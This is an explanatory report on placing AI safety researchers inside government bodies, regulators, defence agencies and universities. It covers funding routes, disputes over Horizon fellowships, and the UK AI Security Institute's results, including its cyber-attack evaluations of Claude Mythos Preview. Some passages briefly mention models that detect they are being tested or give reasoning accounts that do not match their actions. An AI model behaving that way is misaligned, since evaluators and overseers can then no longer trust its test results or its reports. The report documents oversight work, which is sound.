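# Placing AI safety researchers inside government, regulators and universities

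## What does embedding mean, and which gaps should it close?

AI safety is the field that studies how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Many of its researchers work for AI companies or non-profit research groups. Others take jobs in a ministry, a regulator, a defence agency or an economics department, because they expect people there to make important decisions about AI without understanding it well. Embedding means taking a job inside an institution, called the host, whose main purpose is not AI safety research, in order to inform or change what it does. Embedding becomes a bridging strategy when the person also uses the job to connect the safety field with a community that is already responsible for a problem the field neglects.

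Few such posts existed before late 2023. In November of that year, the UK and US governments announced their AI safety institutes, and five other jurisdictions soon set up similar bodies, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). These first-wave institutes are technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. They mainly carry out evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Most of the tests are on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time.

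The UK institute shows the limits of such a body. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four areas for it to test: abilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control, where people can no longer constrain what a system does. According to the paper, the institute is "not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. Companies share information with it voluntarily.

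A regulator can compel companies to cooperate. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models and run its own evaluations. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If an institute's staff find a dangerous capability, they can warn the company and the minister, while staff at the AI Office can open a case.

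### Four jobs

In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took that name in February 2025, was hiring for a team that studies whether tests of frontier models can still be trusted. Some models can now detect that they are being tested, or give a written account of their reasoning that does not match what they did. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement describes the work as building a benchmark for how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, using reasoning records from several companies, and reviewing the companies' own safety arguments before they deploy a model. The findings go to the companies, British officials and allied governments, and some are made public. AISI fits the definition of embedding a little awkwardly, since safety research is its purpose. The job still counts as embedded because AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation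 and Technology, and a government has many aims besides safety.

The equivalent role at a regulator is the technology specialist described in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for about 40 contract staff over 2027, if the budget allows. Specialists develop and run evaluations, as at AISI, but also investigate suspected breaches of the law in a case team with lawyers. The Commission is looking for people who know alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend), red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or loss-of-control risk. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours, on its page *European Union, AI Office*, lists the office among employers that "could be particularly promising for helping AGI go well" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can).

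In defence, the clearest example is the post held by Nathaniel Bastian, a US Army lieutenant colonel and programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. He runs SABER, a programme meant to produce a red team that can attack the AI in battlefield systems before an enemy does. A programme manager has more control over what other people study than most researchers ever get. A safety researcher could take a job like Bastian's, whether or not one already has.

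The example for the economics department has to be an invented one. An economist spends two years among safety researchers and then takes a junior professorship. The economist builds models of wages, ownership and taxation in an economy where AI can do nearly all paid work, publishes them in economics journals, and supervises doctoral students who do the same. The job doesn't involve working on AI systems or advising ministers. If the work succeeds, other economists start to treat transformative AI (AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did) as a normal subject.

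### The argument for going inside

The parts of the following case for embedding appear in print, but the reasoning that connects them is an inference from those parts.

The argument begins with leverage, meaning how much one person's work can change the outcome if a given future comes about. The essay *Different senses of alignment by default* calculates the expected value of an effort by multiplying the probability of a future, the value of the effort in that future, and how tractable the effort is there. Safety work is wasted if AI turns out safe without special effort, and it fails if the problem is close to impossible. The essay therefore concentrates on the middle case, where alignment is hard but solvable, even though it gives that case a probability a bit below 50%. It calls this the working hypothesis of most safety researchers, and suggests that most AI safety grants from the large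 funder Coefficient Giving rest on it too.

A simple model gives the same result. Let *p* be the chance of a good outcome, and suppose it rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as safety work accumulates. One more unit of work then raises *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 when the odds are even, 0.09 when success is 90% likely, and about 0.01 when it is 1% likely, so a researcher who reasons this way will choose to work where the odds are close to even.

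If everyone works on the most likely future, less likely ones can be neglected even when an extra person would contribute more there. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that two futures would be equally bad. Future A has a probability of 40% and 500 people working on it, while Future B has a probability of 10% and five people. If a newcomer's contribution shrinks in proportion to the number of people already there, one more person is worth 0.4/500, or 0.0008, in A and 0.1/5, or 0.02, in B, which is 25 times as much. B is an example of a coverage gap, meaning a plausible course of AI development, or a risk within it, that hardly any competent group is working on. The newcomer would still contribute more in B unless their skills were more than 25 times less useful there, which might be true of a machine-learning researcher facing a question about tax policy.

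*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a future like B in which no AI system rebels. Companies replace workers with AI because it is profitable. Their growing wealth lets them shape policy and public opinion, which brings them more wealth. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer needs. Mass job loss, concentration of power and slow institutional failure reinforce one another. The paper argues that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this. If so, a researcher whose only expertise is alignment can do little to prevent it.

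Careless military use of AI is another neglected scenario, and it can happen with today's systems. DARPA concedes in its description of the *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* programme that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", because researchers have tested the known attacks only in controlled conditions.

Other professions already work on these problems. Labour economists study job loss, competition lawyers study market power, and armed forces have long experience of testing weapons. But their plans may assume that AI will improve slowly and remain a tool. AI safety researchers have thought harder about very capable AI and know much less about wages or procurement. Someone who understands both could help these professions plan for very capable AI and bring their methods back to safety research. This argument depends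 mostly on whether the professions' plans do assume slow progress and AI that remains a tool.

### Knowledge, attention and authority

One new employee does not help equally with every gap a host may have. A host has a knowledge gap if nobody there understands the technology well enough, an attention gap if people could understand the risk but spend their time on something else, and an authority gap if they understand and care but cannot make anyone act.

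| Host | Main gap | What an embedded person could change | Futures it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical institute (AISI) | Authority | The evidence that ministers and companies see | Misuse of frontier models, loss of control |
| Regulator (EU AI Office) | Knowledge, perhaps attention | Which models face investigation, and what the office demands | Misuse, manipulation, loss of control |
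| Defence agency (DARPA) | Knowledge | Which weaknesses get research money | Careless military use |
| Economics department | Attention, and it has no authority | What the profession models and teaches | Mass job loss, concentration of power, slow institutional failure |

The table's entries are judgements, and the economics row has the least support. Still, it is awkward that the slow economic and political futures that motivate the argument fall mostly to universities, which have no power to act on them. The institute and the regulator mainly cover risks that safety researchers already study, so the reason to work there is more that governments need people who understand these risks than that nobody has studied them. There is some overlap, since the AI Security Institute lists "societal resilience" among its research areas and the Commission's call has a line for specialists in the economics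 of AI.

A new employee cannot bring authority either. Only a legislature or a minister can give AISI the power to stop a release. The nearest substitute is personal access, and AISI has some because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

### Weak premises

The gap may not exist, because *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario, and a contested one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques it and a related scenario by Kasirzadeh, and asks by what mechanisms the slow slide would happen. It also points out that such accounts assume, sometimes without stating it, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people steadily lose control. Uninterrupted improvement looks like a safer assumption in late 2026 than it did when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. But steady loss of control is a claim about firms, voters and states, and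 rapid AI progress does not settle it. Economists and political scientists are better placed than safety researchers to judge that claim, which is a reason for contact between the fields. Safety researchers should therefore not arrive sure of the answer.

Some real risks may already have people working on them. For example, the defence establishment found a gap in its own knowledge about enemy attacks on military AI and funded a programme, SABER, to fill it. Commanders trusting a working system too much is a separate problem, and SABER's existence does not show who, if anyone, is working on it.

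Claims that an institution is covered can also be exaggerated. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, written in mid-2026, the head of the French think tank CeSIA recalls senior people saying that an institution was "already covered" when this sometimes meant a single talk in 2023. The essay also reports a search of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance, which found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Exact words are a crude measure, and a looser count found that about 7% raised some worry about loss of control. Both counts suggest an attention gap, at least among the groups that wrote in. CeSIA does this kind of outreach itself, and the author tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

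AISI and the AI Office plainly want the help, since they advertise for it, but other hosts may not. The same essay reports a remark by the policy writer Dean Ball that people in global policy circles have heard of AGI and choose to dismiss it, partly because the idea sounds to them like an American imperial project. It also names "many economists" among the informed people who disagree with the safety field. If economists have considered very capable AI and found the forecasts unconvincing, the gap in the economics department is a disagreement, and a newcomer who treats it as ignorance will not be taken seriously for long. The better course is to put the disputed assumption into a model and let colleagues criticize it.

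The last doubt is how much one person can contribute. One person adds proportionally more to a small host. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU unit that received the new enforcement powers had 36 people, so one specialist adds nearly 3% to its staff. At AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, one more adds less than 1%. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* calls talent the office's "number one bottleneck". The office's safety unit began with a single researcher, Jan Brauner, who came from Oxford and the think tank RAND, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

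Persuasion is also slow. CeSIA's head cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, about the most effective format known, moved attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that a single meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing. This may be the best point in favour of embedding, because a colleague can raise the same concern every week. But repetition only helps if the researcher has something to teach. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for dealing with slow disempowerment. On that problem, an embedded researcher may have nothing to offer beyond a well-informed view of where AI capability is going.

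### Capture, dilution and loss of independence

Capture occurs when an official's or institution's judgement bends towards the interests of a company, funder or other outside party. It need not involve money. Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and social ties, which are common in a small field where the same people move between AI companies and government. IAPS notes that critics of the first institutes worry that their productive and close relationship with industry might affect their impartiality. AISI has a practical reason to stay on good terms with the companies, since it needs their cooperation to test models before release.

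Dilution is the narrowing or softening of safety aims as people fit them to a host's priorities and language. CeSIA's head gives an example from outside government. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. The final text named no specific risk because the drafters feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign. An official whose memo has to pass three managers makes the same calculation more often, and usually cannot refuse to sign the result.

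Independence is the freedom to choose questions, publish findings and criticise the host, the politicians who oversee it or AI companies. Professors normally keep most of this freedom. Civil servants give up much of it when they join, and what remains depends on the terms of the job. In its job advertisement, AISI promises "opportunities to publish", which is weaker than a right to publish. The difference would matter when a researcher's findings embarrassed a minister, or a company whose next model the institute hoped to test.

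## How do safety researchers get in, and who pays them?

How independent an embedded researcher can be depends partly on who pays the salary. There are three main routes in: a government hires the researcher directly, a charity pays for a fellowship, or a university or think tank lends an employee to a government agency. All three exist because few technical people arrive by the ordinary route. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in North America go into government work, according to Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023), citing the institute's own AI Index. That figure is three years old and covers all AI specialties, so the number of safety specialists entering government must be very small.

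### Direct hiring

Direct hiring is the simplest arrangement, but civil service pay is far below what AI companies offer. To compensate, the AI Security Institute (AISI) adds a "technical talent allowance" to base salary. In its 2025 advertisement for *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the lowest level pays £65,000 to £75,000, including a base salary of £35,720. The highest level pays £145,000, with a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The allowance makes up about half the total at every level.

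AISI can therefore compete for technical staff without raising the base pay of other civil servants. A researcher who moves to an ordinary policy job elsewhere in government would probably lose the allowance, and so half their income. The post also requires a security clearance, for which applicants need at least two years of UK residence. This rules out many foreign researchers.

### The Horizon Fellowship

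The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs the best-known fellowship in Washington. It places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. More than 80 fellows have taken full-time placements since 2022, and Horizon was placing another 35 in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. Horizon says it does not select for any view of AI risk, so these totals don't show how many fellows are safety researchers in the sense used here.

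Applicants for Horizon's 2027 cohort answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test, according to Horizon's call in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). They don't need policy experience. They choose one of three tracks: executive branch, Congress or think tank. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' work experience and no PhD, can go only to think tanks.

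From January to March, new fellows train remotely and part-time in how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they approach the hosts they want to work for. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, and each host decides whether to make an offer. Most fellows get several offers. Placements usually begin in the summer and last six months for junior fellows and a year for everyone else, with a possible second term. Horizon pays the fellows, who work under the host's direction.

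Horizon pays a base salary of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to fellows in a new senior grade, plus $17,000 towards benefits. The standard salary was $113,000 a year earlier, according to the listing *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, and $105,000 in 2023. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in a 2023 interview that Horizon deliberately held pay down because paying too much would attract people who would not accept a government salary afterwards (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy). The 15% rise in one year suggests that Horizon now worries more about losing candidates to industry, although it has not given a reason.

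Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation that recommends the organisation to donors, put the figure at 100% when Horizon had placed a little over 50 people. Both figures are high, but people who apply for a policy fellowship already want policy careers, and "policy" here includes think tanks. The fellows whom Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, but the evaluators thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

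Other programmes are shorter or place fewer people. IAPS advertised a summer 2026 fellowship offering three months of supervised policy research and a stipend of $15,000 or $22,000. Even a very junior person can have a good deal of influence if few colleagues know the subject. In 2023, a Stanford summer fellowship sent Avi Gupta, a master's student in computer science, to the White House budget office to help write guidance on how agencies should manage AI risks. He ended up also helping to draft President Biden's executive order on AI, because the small team had the expertise.

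### Secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Secondment means working temporarily for one institution while still employed by another. In the US, its main legal basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which lets universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies. *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the person to have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days in a career position, and all sides to sign a written agreement. The assignment can last two years and be extended by up to two more.

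Secondment takes one of two legal forms. On a "detail", the researcher remains an employee of the home organisation, which normally keeps paying the salary, and the agency can reimburse all, some or none of it. On an "appointment", the agency temporarily employs and pays the researcher. The federal personnel office, OPM, advises in *Intergovernment Personnel Act* that whichever side benefits more should usually bear more of the cost. Under both forms, federal conflict-of-interest law bars researchers from taking part in matters in which they, their family or their home organisation has a financial interest.

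Some of the guidance fits badly with the purpose of fellowships. OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on loan and not to use the programme "to facilitate career changes", but Horizon counts a fellow staying in government as a success. The 90-day rule is also awkward because Horizon starts paying full-time salaries only when a placement begins. Horizon may use other legal authorities for some placements, but its call for applicants does not name one.

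The IPA regulation's list of eligible federal bodies includes the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office but does not name members' offices or committees, although press reports often describe the IPA as the law that lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. Congress has its own rules for fellows. Senate fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, according to *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). A supervisor must also report who pays the fellow and how much. The House ethics manual, quoted in POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, bars duties that would benefit the sponsor directly or indirectly.

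Nobody knows how many AI specialists have entered government through the IPA. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, looked at four departments and agencies. Each took in fewer than 100 people a year, under 1% of its civilian staff, and all of them came on details. GAO also found that OPM lacked complete data on the programme and recommended that it collect them, but OPM disagreed.

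The arrangements differ in what they allow an outsider to do. The last column of this table is a judgement.

| Arrangement | Who pays the researcher | Who bears the cost | Possible source of outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Government | Government | Hope of a later job |
| Horizon fellowship | Horizon | Horizon's donors | Selection, and funding for a second term |
| Detail without reimbursement | Home organisation | Home organisation and its donors | Salary, and the job to return to |
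| Detail with full reimbursement | Home organisation | Government | The job to return to |
| IPA appointment | Government | Government | The job to return to |

### The dispute over the money

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritises AI risk. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal,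 who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

Critics quoted by Politico objected to the funders' financial ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The critics argued that if Congress required licences, established companies could afford them and newcomers could not. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowships "a conflict of interest". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had a separate concern: she feared that fellows preoccupied with extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy.

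Politico's own reporting weakens the financial charge. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, even though the policy was supposedly designed to benefit Moskovitz's investment in the company. (OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did support it.) The charge about attention is harder to dismiss, since Open Philanthropy has never hidden that it cares most about catastrophic risks.

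Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the subject in July 2024 in letters to four agencies. In his letter to the Commerce Department, he noted that agencies had finished every action due within 180 days under Biden's executive order after hiring only 150 people into AI roles (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He suspected that outsiders on IPA assignments had done the rest of the work. He concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from inside, and asked for the name, duties and written agreement of everyone on such an assignment. He also listed officials who had worked at AI companies, including Paul Christiano of the US AI Safety Institute, formerly of OpenAI.

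Cruz was asking for evidence he did not yet have. His claim about outside funding rested on press reports, including Politico's, and he treated a philanthropist with AI investments as if he were an AI company. Secondment is also less unusual than his letter suggested. In a parallel letter to the National Science Foundation, also from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz mentioned that the foundation wanted funding to help support 1,630 IPA positions.

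A 2025 Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, shifted the argument from licensing to export controls on advanced chips. Many effective altruists support these controls. One Horizon fellow had worked to support the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who had also hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for top chips. The newspaper asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no answer.

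The most detailed case is Benjamin Buchanan's. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes it using records released under freedom-of-information law. Buchanan worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the restrictions on chip exports to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

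The same records weaken the charge that a donor paid for a White House adviser. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. Anthropic's letter came after Biden had left office. It shows that the company liked the controls, but it doesn't show that anyone had asked Buchanan for them. The newspaper conceded that ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated anyone's views.

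The remaining connection is a personal network. A former director hired a former colleague, and one donor had paid for the place where they both worked. GAO found that agencies usually filled IPA posts through existing relationships rather than open advertisements. Conflict-of-interest law offers little protection here. It covers the home organisation's financial interests but, on a plain reading, not those of a donor to that organisation who also owned shares in an AI company. In 2025, Moskovitz moved a stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

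### How good are the replies?

Horizon's main reply is that fellows work for their hosts. Horizon does not assign fellows to offices or take policy positions, and Zwetsloot said it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Heinrich's office told Politico that senior aides supervised its fellow. Supervision makes it hard for a funder to give orders, but is a weaker safeguard against a fellow's own opinions. Offices that take fellows do so because they lack expertise, and a supervisor without it may not notice when technical advice is one-sided.

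The second reply is that some fellows disagree with the funder. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows' views varied widely, which is hard to check. The newspaper also reported that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Those essays are public and are decent evidence that Horizon does not demand loyalty, though they do not show how common dissent is among fellows.

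Buchanan's third reply was that Congress passed the IPA to bring technical academics into government, which is only partly right. According to GAO's *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989), Congress wanted mainly to strengthen state and local government, and agencies did not use the act mainly to bring in university staff until 1975. GAO suggested that Congress might clarify the programme's purpose, but Congress did not act. Borrowing a Georgetown professor is therefore a lawful and long-established use of the act, even if it was not the original aim.

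Both parties have used these routes. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Buchanan pointed out that Trump, like Biden, had used the IPA to hire AI experts. The nonprofit database Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, who became Trump's science adviser in 2025, as a Horizon board member. This evidence counters the claim that the fellowship is a Democratic project, but the worry about its funders remains, because they may want influence with both parties.

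### What would prove that a funder steered a decision?

The clearest proof of a funder's influence would be a message or grant condition asking for a particular position, followed by a change in what the official or office did. A case in which a fellow lost a second term after arguing against the funder's view would be nearly as strong. Politico, Cruz and the Washington Examiner have produced neither kind of evidence.

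Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, that described people who shared the funder's concern with global catastrophic risks as possible candidates for the fellowship. The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's later fellowship page dropped the language about shared interests. The document matters more than most of the connections in the article, because a funder who helps to choose fellows has less need to instruct them. But it concerns the programme's first year, and Open Philanthropy says that even then it played no active part in screening or placing fellows.

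Politico also obtained an April 2023 email in which Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, circulated a licensing proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for AI research that month, but denied that the money had affected its recommendations. Alstott worked at a think tank, not inside government, and the email is evidence of ordinary policy advocacy by someone whose employer Open Philanthropy funded.

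Donors could also have an effect without sending any message. To test for this, researchers could follow offices that wanted a Horizon fellow and see whether those that got one moved closer to Open Philanthropy's positions than those that did not get one. Comparing offices with fellows to all other offices would be misleading, because a senator who already worries about AI is more likely to want a fellow. None of the critics has offered either comparison.

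The lack of proof is only modestly reassuring, because the records are so poor. Auditors can find abuse when they get access to the files. HUD OIG's *HUD Did Not Effectively Negotiate, Execute, or Manage Its Agreements*, which reviewed the agreements themselves, found that staff at the US housing department had altered standard documents and used the IPA to get around other hiring rules, though no funder was steering policy in that case. Horizon's donors are also only partly visible. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which collects tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Of this, $11.8 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from donors whom the filings do not identify. Agencies must already keep a copy of every IPA agreement.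 If they published the cost-sharing terms, outsiders could at least see which AI advisers a private organisation was paying for.

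## What has the UK AI Security Institute achieved with safety researchers on its staff?

If embedding researchers works anywhere, it should work at AISI, which is one of the best-funded bodies of its kind and has hired well-known safety researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has also moved closer to the centre of power. AISI was part of the science ministry until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister. He broke up the ministry and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

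The AI Security Institute puts its budget at £66 million a year. That is nearly nine times the approximately $10 million its US counterpart was due to receive in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. The institute's technical team grew from just over 30 people in May 2024 to more than 100 by 2026. Many team members turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. The institute's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest.

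Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, previously led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. Adam Beaumont, its interim director until mid-2026, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI says its other technical staff come from company, academic and nonprofit labs but gives no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many had been safety researchers. This makes it harder to assign credit for AISI's results. For example, a former GCHQ officer may have contributed more to a test of hacking ability than an alignment researcher did. Only a few results can be traced to a named person from the safety field.

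Leung gave up both her AISI post and her job as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's access to the Prime Minister therefore no longer depends on one person holding both jobs. Leung still advises the government part-time. Irving announced in 2026 that he was leaving to start a nonprofit.

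### The Mythos evaluation, step by step

AISI's best-known work is its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in April 2026. Its access to the model can be traced to May 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to let officials test their models before release. The companies promised "early or priority access", but nobody had settled what that meant, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to run deeper tests. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request.

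The officials also worried that companies might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and AISI agreed not to type classified information into the models. Its testers can ask about a harmless virus instead. Irving told TIME that if a model gives detailed laboratory advice on a harmless virus, it can do the same for a dangerous one.

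Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the US to get access for safety testing.

AISI ran two kinds of test, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a challenge before April 2025. These challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also built simulated networks in which an attacker must link many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to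 finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos failed on Cooling Tower, a second network that simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would do against the equipment itself.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. It said it was not yet clear whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The sample was also small, and three successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

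AISI published these results six days after Anthropic's announcement. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs, and referred them to a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In May it tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear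 all cyberattack simulations*.

Much less is public about what AISI told Anthropic and ministers. Xander Davies, who leads an AISI red team, told the New York Times that when his team finds problems, companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". He was describing AISI's usual practice, and AISI's account of the Mythos tests doesn't mention any changes Anthropic made because of them. Irving later wrote that the results had "wide pick-up" in the UK and other governments, and the New York Times reported that security experts cited them widely. The newsletter essay *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* reports that the Chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event, but it links that warning to the thousands of vulnerabilities Mythos had found, a finding that did not come from AISI.

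Anthropic had already decided to hold the model back when AISI published its test results, so AISI probably contributed mainly by confirming the danger. A company that calls its own model too dangerous to release may be advertising it. AISI had no product to sell, which probably made the warning more credible to officials, but there is no public record of a minister deciding differently because of AISI's tests.

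### What else can AISI take credit for?

The table grades the evidence for each of AISI's main effects. "Documented" means public records or outsiders confirm the effect. "Self-reported" means only AISI, its staff or the government vouches for it. "Inferred" means the effect fits AISI's work but nobody has recorded the link.

| Effect | Did it happen? | Did AISI staff make the difference? |
|---|---|---|
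| Governments used the Mythos results | Self-reported | Inferred |
| The prime minister repeated AISI's warning on loss of control | Documented | Documented for his words, inferred for his policy |
| Other evaluators adopted the Inspect testing tool | Documented | Documented |
| 60 outside alignment projects received grants | Self-reported, but easy to check | Inferred |
| The Seoul commitments got their technical details right | Self-reported | Self-reported |
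| Companies fixed flaws before release | Self-reported | Self-reported |
| Companies began monitoring their own AI agents | Self-reported | Inferred |

The clearest case of AISI's advice reaching the prime minister is the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, addressed to him on 29 November 2026. The next day his office published the letter, and Burnham quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee. AISI believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, which is the safety field's central worry. Burnham said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

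The letter may not have changed Burnham's mind, though. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. The week before, a cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. Because his office released the letter on the day of the hearing, he may have asked for it to support a position he already held.

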